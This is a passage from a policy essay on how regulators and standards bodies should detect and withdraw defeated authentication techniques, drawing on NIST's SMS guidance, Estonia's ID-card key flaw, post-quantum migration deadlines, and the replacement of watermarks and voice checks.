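The AI Act also has a review clause, *Article 112*, which requires the European Commission to check the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices once a year. The Commission must also report on broader questions, including the list of AI systems that need transparency measures, by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. A separate report on the whole Act is due by 2 August 2029.

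| Review | Interval | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EU marking Code | At least every two years | The Code, including its marking techniques |
| AI Act, annual check | One year | High-risk uses and prohibited practices |
| AI Act, first report | August 2028, then every four years | Which systems need transparency, and how well supervision works |
| AI Act, general report | August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act |
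| NIST's authentication guidelines | Eight years between the last two editions | All login techniques |

The most frequent review in the table covers the whole Act rather than specific techniques, so the Commission could discuss a failed watermark in its report but does not have to. A July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to monitor codes of practice "regularly", without setting an interval, and lets it impose common rules on marking if it finds the Code inadequate (Council of the European Union (2026)).

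NIST's editions came eight years apart. If adversaries defeated a login technique at a random moment in between, users had to wait four years on average for the next edition. Drafting took up much of the eight years. Temoshok and colleagues released the first public draft in December 2022, 31 months before the final text.

The long gap also delayed a requirement to detect presentation attacks. NIST said in 2017 that it was considering this requirement for future editions. It introduced the requirement eight years later, and only for face recognition.

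### What shortens the exposure period

Let $T$ be the interval between reviews, $D$ the time from a review to a decision, and $M$ the time users need to migrate to a replacement. If a defeat is equally likely at any moment, the next review is half an interval away on average. The average exposure period is therefore

$$\frac{T}{2} + D + M$$

With a review every two years, a defeated technique waits an average of one year for its next review. Adding six months to decide and three years to migrate, the average time from defeat to the end of migration is 1 + 0.5 + 3, or 4.5 years.

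| Change | $T/2$ | $D$ | $M$ | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 years |
| Review every year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 years |
| Notice every defeat at once | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 years |
| Migrate in six months | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 years |

Halving the review interval shortens exposure by six months, while cutting migration to six months shortens it by two and a half years. Even an authority that noticed every defeat immediately would leave people exposed for three and a half years if migration took three years. An authority with a limited budget may therefore do more good by preparing replacements than by holding more reviews.

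The formula assumes that reviews never miss a defeat. Careless reviews lengthen exposure, as careless renewals do. If each review has a 50% chance of catching a defeat, the total rises to 6.5 years, or to five years if reviews are annual.

The formula also counts every user as exposed until the last one has migrated. If users leave at a steady rate over the three-year migration, the average user is exposed for three years instead of 4.5. The formula also treats each defeat as an isolated event, but one new AI model might defeat several techniques in the same month. The authority would then have a queue of decisions, and $D$ would grow when speed mattered most.

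### Codes sent by text message

Many services ask for a password and then text a code to the customer's phone. The code is meant to show that the person logging in has the phone. A thief can get around this by persuading the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card (SIM swapping), or by building a fake bank website that asks for the code and immediately passes it to the real site. NIST explained in 2017 that nothing ties a typed code to the session in which the customer meant to use it.

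In July 2016, NIST proposed phasing out SMS authentication codes. It called the method "deprecated" in its draft and said future releases would not allow it, as quoted in Schneier's *NIST is No Longer Recommending Two-Factor Authentication Using SMS* (2016). NIST had signalled the change that May, according to The Register's *US standards lab says SMS is no good for authentication* (2016).

NIST explained in a blog post that "deprecated" meant "you can use this puppy for now, but it's on its way out", and gave two reasons. Researchers had shown that intercepting or redirecting text messages in bulk was getting easier and more successful. Some phone numbers also belonged to internet services protected only by a password, so a code sent to one might add no more protection than a second password. But NIST still considered a password with a texted code much safer than a password alone.

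In the final edition of June 2017, NIST created restricted status, a grade between approved and banned, instead of banning the codes or setting an end date. An organisation that uses a restricted technique must accept that the risk will probably grow, and must stop using it if it judges the risk to anyone unacceptable. The organisation also has four duties, which affect the exposure period in different ways.

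| Duty | How it can shorten exposure |
|---|---|
| Offer at least one unrestricted alternative | Users can leave before any ban |
| Tell users about the risks and the alternatives | More users have a reason to leave |
| Include the added risk to users in the risk assessment | The organisation may stop before NIST tells it to |
| Write a plan for migrating to something else | Less work remains if a ban comes |

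The 2025 edition kept these duties. Temoshok and colleagues list codes sent by text or voice call over the telephone network as the only restricted technique, and note that NIST may adjust that status as threats change. They also recommend checking for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code.

Restricted status lets an authority respond when a technique is weakening but still useful. Texted codes stop a thief who has only a list of stolen passwords, so an immediate ban would make some accounts less safe if their owners went back to passwords alone. If planning takes one of the three years in the earlier example, having the required plan ready in advance also cuts average exposure from 4.5 years to 3.5.

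The weakness of restricted status is that it can last indefinitely. Nine years after NIST described texted codes as on their way out, it still allowed them. An organisation has to plan for a possible ban but doesn't have to act on the plan. An alternative also protects only the people who switch to it, and a thief with a fake website can target the rest. Where fraudsters have defeated the codes, continuing to allow them meets the earlier test for lock-in.

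NIST was firmer with a related technique. Some services asked users to compare a code on their phone with one on their screen and tap to approve the login. Attackers sent repeated requests until the user approved one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts this method and requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other (Temoshok et al.). The replacement needed no new equipment, which probably made the old method much easier to withdraw than texted codes.

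### Regulators that set an end date

Singapore moved faster than the United States for customers who had activated a digital token, which is software in the bank's app that confirms a login. On 9 July 2024 its central bank and banking association announced that the major retail banks would phase out one-time codes for these customers' logins within three months (Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks in Singapore to strengthen resilience against phishing scams* (2024)). They said fake bank websites had made it easier for scammers to obtain the codes. DBS made the switch 20 days after the announcement, according to its *Making your digibank online login more resistant to phishing scams*.

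The deadline could be short because these customers already had the replacement, a token, on their phones. The banks encouraged everyone else to activate one but let them keep using codes. Singapore therefore quickly ended reliance on codes for most of the people who could switch easily, and postponed the harder task of moving the rest.

The United Arab Emirates set a broader deadline. Its central bank told banks to move customers from codes sent by text or email to approval in an app, starting on 25 July 2025 (Al Amir, in *New rule*). All licensed financial institutions had to finish by the end of March 2026. About a week before the deadline, banks said that most customers had already switched (Khaleej Times, *No more OTPs*, 2026). The rest could still include many people without a suitable phone, for whom a deadline matters most.

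If migration took eight months in the earlier example, average exposure would fall from 4.5 years to about 2.2. But these periods do not transfer easily to other services. A bank can require an app because most of its customers already use one, and a customer who objects can go to another bank. NIST's guidelines cover public services, whose users usually can't switch to another provider.

The two deadlines show that an authority need not wait for a scheduled review, since the central bank in each country had the power to act and chose a date. Neither case shows that a central bank would have to act, however, and a good trigger should not depend on officials' initiative.

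### What a usable trigger needs

A trigger needs a threshold of evidence, a named decision-maker, a deadline and an emergency power. Without a threshold, officials can always ask for more proof. If no one in particular has to decide, agencies can wait for each other, as they did with credit-file questions. The emergency power covers the time between a serious warning and a final decision.

The sample clause on face checks could gain three paragraphs:

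> 4a. The Authority shall open a review within seven days if a recognised laboratory reports that an attack with commonly available tools succeeded in at least 14 of 100 attempts, or if providers report a sharp rise in accounts opened by impostors.
>
> 4b. The Authority shall publish a finding within 60 days. If it needs longer, it shall require a second check until it has decided.
>
> 4c. While a review is open, the Authority may require a second check immediately, for up to 90 days at a time.

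The threshold for opening a review should be lower than the threshold for withdrawing the technique. Suppose that a real attack would cause €20 million in losses before the authority could otherwise respond. Requiring a second check would cost €1 million and prevent half of those losses, while withdrawing the technique would cost €8 million and prevent all of them. Let $P$ be the probability that the attack is real. The second check is worthwhile if

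$$P \times 10 > 1$$

or if $P$ is above 10%. Withdrawal saves a further €10 million if the attack is real, but costs €7 million more, so it is the better choice only if $P$ is above 70%. An authority with no option between approval and withdrawal would do nothing until $P$ reached 40%, the point at which withdrawal pays for itself. Restricted status is therefore most useful while the evidence is incomplete.

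The amended AI Act already has something like a review trigger, which lets a national authority ask the AI Office to assess a suspected breach by certain AI companies. The request must set out the facts and the rule in question, and the Office has four months to say whether it will use its powers. But a company whose watermark anyone can remove has not necessarily broken a rule, so techniques that fail without a breach need a similar procedure, with a threshold, a decision-maker and a deadline.

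### Three difficult reports

Suppose a researcher publishes a program that removes a company's watermark from pictures, and the company replies that the program ruins them. Both may be right about different pictures. The authority can have the company mark 200 new pictures, run the program on them, and ask people who do not know the purpose of the test to judge whether the results still look good. If the mark disappears from 120 pictures and 90 of those still look good, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. The authority also needs to know how much each attempt costs. The rule should state in advance who supplies the pictures and who runs the detector, so that the two sides do not argue about the test.

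There was no such procedure in the dispute over German video identification. A shared finding would not have forced gematik and BaFin to take the same action, but it would have required BaFin to explain why it kept a technique that hackers had beaten.

A secret attack is harder to handle because nobody can publish the evidence. Paragraph 4a, as written, would not cover an attack like those that AI companies reported privately to governments before December 2026, so a trigger for cryptography should accept a confidential demonstration. As with the public RSA challenges, the finder could prove the attack without revealing it, here by forging a signature for a new key that the authority creates. If one forgery costs millions of dollars, the authority would instead have to let a few experts read the method in confidence.

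The authority should still name the affected technique wherever it can. Officials could also use secrecy to hide weak evidence. The 90-day limit on emergency measures helps prevent this if a different group of experts has to confirm the evidence before each renewal.

False alarms are unavoidable, but the threshold can make them rare. A face check that lets through 7% of attacks, the limit NIST recommends, would by chance let through 14 or more of 100 attacks about 1% of the time. If laboratories ran 20 such tests a year on checks of this quality, chance would cause a false alarm about once every five years. A badly designed test is probably a more common cause, so a second laboratory should repeat the attack before the authority withdraws anything.

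Some false alarms may be deliberate. A company that sells fingerprint readers would benefit if regulators lost confidence in face checks, and could pay for tests until one gave the result it wanted. Requiring laboratories to register tests before running them would make this harder, because the authority could also see the tests that didn't give that result. In the earlier example, a false alarm that led only to a second check would cost €1 million, compared with €8 million for a mistaken withdrawal. After a false alarm, the authority should also publish what went wrong, so that organisations do not abandon a sound technique because of a rumour.

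### Who should decide

Establishing that a technique has been defeated is mainly technical work. Whether to withdraw it also depends on who uses it and what alternatives they have, and few bodies are good at judging both.

| Body | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Strong on the technique | Members may sell it | Slow if a change needs a new edition |
| Regulator | Strong on users and markets | Works closely with the industry | Fast when it has the power and wants to act |
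| Court | Relies on expert witnesses | Strong | Slow, and only when someone sues |
| Independent panel | Strong if well chosen | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Fast, but usually cannot bind anyone |

A standards body has the best claim to judge its own technique, because its staff know how the technique works and follow the research. NIST recognised the problem with texted codes in 2016, long before many regulators acted. But NIST cannot compel a bank to stop using the codes, and changes to its own guidance have had to wait for new editions, which come years apart. People who have spent a decade developing a standard may also be slow to accept that it has failed.

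Regulators can compel companies to change, and usually know how a ban would affect customers. The central banks of Singapore and the Emirates acted within months, but the DEA missed a legal deadline by years. A regulator that has recommended a technique may also fear that withdrawing the recommendation will look like admitting an error, or expose banks to claims from customers.

Courts are the least suited to decide first whether a technique has been defeated. A judge normally hears about a technique only after someone has lost money, and decides what was reasonable at the time of the loss. Two judges could hear different experts and reach opposite conclusions about the same face check. Courts are better suited to appeals, in which they decide whether the authority followed its own rules and had enough evidence.

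A panel of outside experts can work quickly. CIRG needed only about two weeks to assess Anthropic's lattice results. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel to issue alerts about systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 112*. But in a small field, the people best able to judge an attack may have designed the technique, may have found the attack or may work for a competitor. Public funding and published declarations of interest would reduce this problem but not remove it.

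It would probably be best for a standing panel to decide whether adversaries have defeated the technique, and for the regulator to decide what to do about it. In the sample clause, the panel would make the finding under paragraph 4b and the regulator would keep the emergency power. Companies could appeal to a court, but the second check would stay in place during the appeal so that a supplier could not keep a defeated technique in use by suing.

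The regulator might ignore the panel's finding that a technique has been defeated. To guard against this, the rule could automatically move the technique to restricted status 30 days after the finding unless the regulator publishes reasons for deciding otherwise. This gives an unelected panel considerable power, so the automatic step should go no further than restriction. A ban could lock people out of their accounts, and the official who orders one should be accountable to them.

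## Migration to a replacement

Migration can be the longest part of the exposure period. In 2017, Estonia stopped relying on faulty signature keys in 760,000 identity cards about nine weeks after learning of the fault. US federal agencies have until 2035 to finish replacing the signature algorithms that quantum computers threaten, and some of their equipment may be impossible to update.

### The steps in order

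An organisation first lists every place where it uses the old technique. Someone then has to approve an alternative. For a while the organisation accepts both techniques (parallel running), so that users can move at different times. At cut-over it stops using the old technique for anything new, such as a new signature or a new customer. At revocation it stops accepting the old technique at all. It also has to decide which of the old technique's results to still treat as valid.

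| Step | What a rule can require |
|---|---|
| Inventory | A complete list by a set date, and a named person responsible for it |
| Approved alternative | At least one tested replacement that the same attack does not defeat |
| Parallel running | A maximum length, with the new technique as the default |
| Cut-over | A date after which nobody buys, issues or enrols anything under the old technique |
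| Revocation | A final date, and a power to suspend earlier |
| Old records and credentials | A cut-off date for trusting them, and fresh checks where a mistake would be serious |

Cut-over does not stop a forger who can calculate private keys. In an emergency, the authority may therefore have to revoke or suspend the old technique before most users have moved, which temporarily locks some of them out.

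Organisations can complete the first two steps in advance, because neither depends on the technique having been defeated. NIST requires a migration plan for texted codes, which is a modest version of this preparation.

### Estonia's identity cards

Nearly all Estonians have an identity card with a chip that holds a private key. They use it to log in to public and private services and to make legally binding signatures. On 30 August 2017 an international team of researchers told Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) that many of these keys were unsafe. The chips came from the German manufacturer Infineon and had passed official security certification. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that about 800,000 cards were affected, in a country of 1.3 million people.

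An RSA key is the product of two secret prime numbers. Finding large primes is slow work for a small chip, so Infineon's software took a shortcut and produced only primes of the form

$$p = k \times M + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

where $M$ is a fixed product of many small primes, and $k$ and $a$ differ from key to key. This left too little to chance. In a toy version with $M = 210$, a large prime chosen at random can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but a prime from the formula can leave only 12.

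For the real keys, the attack had to try only about $2^{34}$ (17 billion) possibilities, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* by Cybernetica, a technology company that worked on the repair. Breaking one key would use about $1,000 of electricity and take about 140 years on a single processor, or just over seven weeks on 1,000 processors. Few thieves would spend that much to impersonate a random citizen, but a rich person's identity might be worth it. The researchers noted that compromising 10% of the cards used in a national vote might be enough to tip the result, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017).

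Cybernetica estimated that designing, certifying and handing out new cards would take at least a year. But the existing chip could also use elliptic curves, which the flaw did not affect. Engineers wrote an update that switched the card to a new elliptic-curve key and certificate. Cardholders could install it from a home computer or at a police service point.

| Date | Event | Days since the warning |
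|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | Researchers warn RIA | 0 |
| 25 October | RIA releases the update | 56 |
| 31 October | Active renewal begins | 62 |
| 3 November | Police suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards | 65 |
| 8 December | About 327,000 cards renewed | 100 |
| 1 April 2018 | Date set for permanently revoking the rest | 214 |

After 3 November, any service that checked certificates properly would reject an affected key, so the exposure ended even for people who had done nothing. Five weeks later, 43% of the suspended cards were working again. The other cardholders could not use theirs online, though many probably rarely did. Their cards remained valid as physical identity documents, according to SC Magazine's *Estonia suspends national 760,000 ID cards found prone to encryption vulnerability*.

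The response had faults. Estonia kept issuing vulnerable cards until 25 October, almost two months after the warning. The update system had technical problems when active renewal began, because nobody had prepared it for so many cards at once. The authorities did set sensible priorities. Global Voices reports that they began with an estimated 35,000 people who needed the card for their work, such as doctors and officials. It also quotes the prime minister as saying, the day before the suspension, that the government knew of no identity theft.

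### Why Estonia could move quickly

Most of what the engineers needed already existed. Estonia had a system for updating cards remotely, and earlier in 2017 had used it to replace certificates that relied on SHA-1, according to the University of Tartu. Mobile-ID, a phone-based alternative to the card, had moved to elliptic curves some years before, so most services could already check elliptic-curve signatures. Cybernetica considered longer RSA keys but found that the chip could not generate them. It chose the curve P-384 mainly because operating systems and applications supported it.

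Estonia could also suspend certificates, whereas other affected countries revoked theirs, according to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). The holder of a suspended card could still renew it from home, but people who missed the deadline in the SHA-1 replacement had their certificates revoked and needed a new card.

A rule could require in advance a second algorithm on every device, a tested way to update it, and a power to suspend. The updating system should also have enough capacity for everyone to use it in the same week. Other countries would find it harder to copy Estonia's central control over its cards. Estonia was also lucky that the people who found the flaw reported it before publishing. RIA complained that it had expected suppliers and international warning systems to alert it, and that both had failed.

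### The post-quantum deadlines

Estonia had to change one kind of card, but the post-quantum transition affects every system that uses public-key cryptography. Many organisations do not know all the places where they use it.

President Trump signed an executive order on migration to post-quantum cryptography on 22 June 2026. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the order as moving the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. But the order's text (Federal Register, 2026) applies the earlier dates only to "high value assets" and "high impact systems", and allows an extra year for signatures. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget director's instructions to agencies, keeps the 2035 deadline for everything else.

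| Date | Requirement | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2026 | Submit a migration plan | Federal, except national security |
| 1 January 2027 | Buy only products with quantum-resistant algorithms | New national security purchases |
| End of 2030 | Agree secret keys by post-quantum methods | Most important federal systems, except national security |
| End of 2031 | Sign by post-quantum methods | The same systems |
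| 2035 | Finish the migration | Remaining federal systems |

Signature algorithms can usually be replaced later than encryption algorithms. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer exists, but a forged login is useful only if the service still accepts the old algorithm. This assumes that the threat comes from quantum computers. If the weaknesses that AI companies reported in December allow forgery on ordinary computers, replacing the affected algorithms in 2031 would be too late.

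The order avoids two mistakes from earlier cases. It defines digital signatures by NIST's current standard "or any successor policy", so the definition will change with the standard, unlike the fixed references in DEA's prescription rule. It also required each agency to name an official to lead the migration, whereas no one had a clear duty to withdraw credit-file questions.

Unlike the other dates, the January 2027 date applies to purchases, not systems already in use. According to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, all national security systems must be quantum-resistant by 2035. Suppose an operator replaces a tenth of its equipment every year. If everything it buys from January 2027 is resistant, 40% of its equipment will be resistant by the end of 2030 and 90% by the end of 2035. A rule on purchases costs little and stops the operator from adding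 vulnerable equipment, but the operator would still have to replace the last tenth early to meet the 2035 deadline.

On 2 December 2026, NSA (2026) advised operators to list their public-key algorithms, their signatures and the methods their devices use to check firmware, a device's built-in software. It gave priority to firmware signatures and "hardware roots of trust", the parts of a device that control which software it will run, because these may be impossible to update after purchase. It also advised operators to plan to replace the hardware where necessary.

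R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that the NSA called for immediate action, but the steps it listed will take months or years to complete. Operators cannot issue new certificates until they have set up the authorities that sign them. R Street suggests reading "immediately" as an instruction to begin, since rushing to finish would cause outages. Supply is also limited because NIST has validated so few post-quantum modules. The executive order gave NIST until 19 December to revise its validation process so that it works faster.

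### Agility and its costs

Agility would make later migrations easier. NIST's guidance, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), describes how slow a change can be without it. NIST standardised the encryption algorithm AES in 2001 to replace Triple DES, which was itself a temporary measure, but did not fully disallow Triple DES until 2024.

In an agile system, applications use a separate software library to create signatures instead of containing their own signature algorithms. An administrator's settings determine which algorithm the library uses, so the administrator can change it for many applications at once. Some standards bodies apply the same idea to documents. They put the rules for how two computers communicate in one document and the list of required algorithms in another, so they can update the list without reopening the rules. The sample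 clause on face checks similarly separates the lasting duty from the technique.

Agility makes systems more complex. A secure connection may need one algorithm each for agreeing a key, signing, encrypting and hashing. Three choices for each give 81 combinations, and four give 256. Testers are unlikely to try them all, and Barker and colleagues warn that errors can go unnoticed in code for rarely used options. They advise removing options that nobody uses.

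A system that accepts two algorithms is also open to a downgrade attack. Suppose a phone and a server both support a strong new algorithm and a weak old one. The phone sends the server a list of the algorithms it supports. An attacker on the network deletes the new one from the list, so the server picks the old one, which the attacker can break. The phone and the server can expose the deletion by authenticating their whole exchange, but if they use a weak algorithm for this, the attacker can forge the authentication too.

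The surest remedy is to remove the old algorithm. Administrators often hesitate to do this because it may cut off customers with old equipment, whereas adding a new algorithm rarely upsets anyone. A fixed end date for parallel running gives administrators a reason to act and lets them hold whoever set the date responsible for the disruption.

Agile software also needs hardware with spare capacity. A signature from ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standard, takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for an RSA signature of roughly the same strength against ordinary computers. A device with memory for only the smaller signature cannot switch, however flexible its software. The NSA therefore asks for spare processing power and memory in new equipment. For an electronic lock that would cost $50 to replace, an extra 50 cents' worth of memory is worth buying if there is more than a 1% chance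 that the lock will need a larger algorithm during its life.

### When one advance defeats both techniques

A second approved technique helps only if it survives whatever defeats the first. Estonia's cards supported both RSA and elliptic curves. Elliptic curves were a good backup in 2017, because the flaw was in how the chip generated RSA keys, but a large quantum computer would break both.

An authority should compare the assumptions behind its approved techniques before counting them as alternatives. Vought names FALCON as a signature algorithm that NIST might recommend if researchers find weaknesses in the current ones. Like ML-DSA, FALCON relies on structured lattices, so it would be a poor backup against an advance in attacks on lattices in general. SLH-DSA, which NIST has already standardised, relies only on hash functions. It is slower and its signatures can be tens of kilobytes long,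 but this may be acceptable for a firmware update that a device checks once a month.

Hybrids, which combine two algorithms, offer another kind of protection, but Vought calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Barker and colleagues add that an organisation may have to migrate twice, first to the hybrid and then to the post-quantum algorithm alone. A hybrid makes most sense where people distrust the new algorithm and would suffer badly if it failed.

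### Signatures made before the change

Revoking a key raises the question of what to do with contracts signed with it. Estonia requires a time stamp on legally binding digital signatures, so signers could show they had signed before information about the flaw became available, and they did not have to sign years of documents again.

Time-stamping signed documents works only if nobody exploited the flaw before the cut-off date, because a time stamp cannot rule out an earlier forgery. The stamp is also a digital signature, so a document that has to last for 30 years needs a new stamp, made with a stronger algorithm, before the old one fails.

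Estonia faced a harder problem when it learned that a card manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip. Whoever generated such a key could use it without the card or its PIN. The police decided to invalidate the certificates of nearly 12,500 cards, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, but existing signatures stayed valid. As with Nikon's cameras, time stamps were little help because the flaw was there from the start. The decision to keep the signatures valid relied on officials' statement that they knew of no misuse. That was probably reasonable, since cancelling every signature would have harmed thousands of honest people, but a court should still let people challenge individual signatures.

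Barker and colleagues describe a similar compromise for encryption, in which an administrator can forbid people to encrypt new files with Triple DES but let them open old ones. An organisation could keep the software that checks old signatures while refusing new documents signed the same way.

### Replacing a watermark that people can forge

If somebody publishes a program that copies an AI company's watermark onto any photograph, the company first lists the products that embed the watermark and the platforms that read it. It then needs a replacement that the program cannot copy. A new secret key may not be enough if the program transfers whatever pattern it finds.

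During parallel running, the company could embed both the old and the new mark in each new picture so that platforms with old detectors still recognise it. Its own detector should immediately start warning that the old mark alone proves nothing, because each day of delay helps forgers. Once the platforms have updated their detectors, the company stops embedding the old mark.

Pictures the company has already marked will keep the old mark. If the company kept fingerprints of its output, it can still confirm that a particular picture came from its system. An archived copy from before the forging program appeared also helps, because it shows that the mark predates the program, just as a time stamp can show that a signature was made before anyone could forge it.

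The remaining marks are still useful for statistics. If ten million pictures carry the old mark and forgers have added it to 10,000 genuine photographs, well over 99% of marked pictures are still AI-generated. But forgers concentrate on photographs that matter. If 300 of the 500 marked photographs in dispute are genuine ones with a forged mark, the mark is wrong in most of the cases where people want to rely on it.

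Image generators that people have installed on their own computers will keep embedding the old mark until their owners update them. Some owners may never do so, so detectors must continue to read the old mark.

### Replacing a voice check

Suppose a bank has to replace voice comparison for two million telephone customers. Its inventory should list what a caller can do after passing the check, such as hear a balance or change the phone number on the account. The bank chooses approval in its app as the main replacement. At cut-over it stops enrolling voices, and at revocation it stops accepting them and deletes the stored voice templates.

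Parallel running lets a thief with a voice clone attempt a human version of the downgrade attack, by telling the bank that the app is not working and asking to use the voice check instead. The bank can prevent this by no longer offering the voice check to customers who have activated the app, and by limiting what anyone else can do after passing it.

The bank also has to review changes it approved using the old check. If a thief used a voice clone to register a new phone, the bank will send the replacement check, an app approval, to the thief. If 40,000 customers changed their number by telephone after cheap voice clones appeared, writing to all of them would cost $80,000 at $2 a letter. Some thieves will have changed the postal address too, so the bank should use the address it held before the number changed.

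About 100,000 of the customers, or 5%, may have no suitable phone for the app. The bank could call them back on a registered landline, give them a small device that generates codes, or see them at a branch. If each needs 15 minutes of help, that is about a year's work for 15 full-time employees. A large bank can afford this if it plans ahead, and a rule can require it to have the alternatives ready before the switch. The alternatives also need to be hard for thieves to abuse.

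Estonia extended the opening hours of police service points and set up temporary ones in shopping centres at weekends, and another 26,000 people began using Mobile-ID. But RIA observed that face-to-face identification and handwritten signatures were no longer an acceptable alternative for most of the nearly 5,000 services that used the card. An organisation that closes its counters to save money therefore makes its next migration harder, and regulators could reasonably ask it to show how customers would get access if its main check suddenly stopped working.

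### Devices that cannot change

Some equipment cannot switch to a new algorithm. The functions built into most chips are permanent, and the first code a device runs at startup may contain a fixed public key and a fixed method for checking signatures. Fixing the key and method protects the device from tampering until the method fails, after which anyone who can forge the signature may be able to install unauthorized software.

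Vought tells agencies to identify systems that can support neither post-quantum algorithms nor hybrids, and to prioritize replacing or retiring them. Where that takes time, an agency can put a newer device, which Barker and colleagues call a crypto gateway, between the old equipment and the network to handle the cryptography. The gateway can protect messages and block forged updates that arrive over the network, but it can't stop someone with physical access to the old device from loading forged software.

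These instructions bind federal agencies, but a household with an unsafe lock or camera has no migration lead and may never hear of the problem. Lawmakers could require manufacturers to state at the time of sale how long they will supply updates and whether the signature algorithm can be changed. They could also make the manufacturer pay for a replacement if the algorithm fails within that period, which would give it a reason to fit the extra memory.
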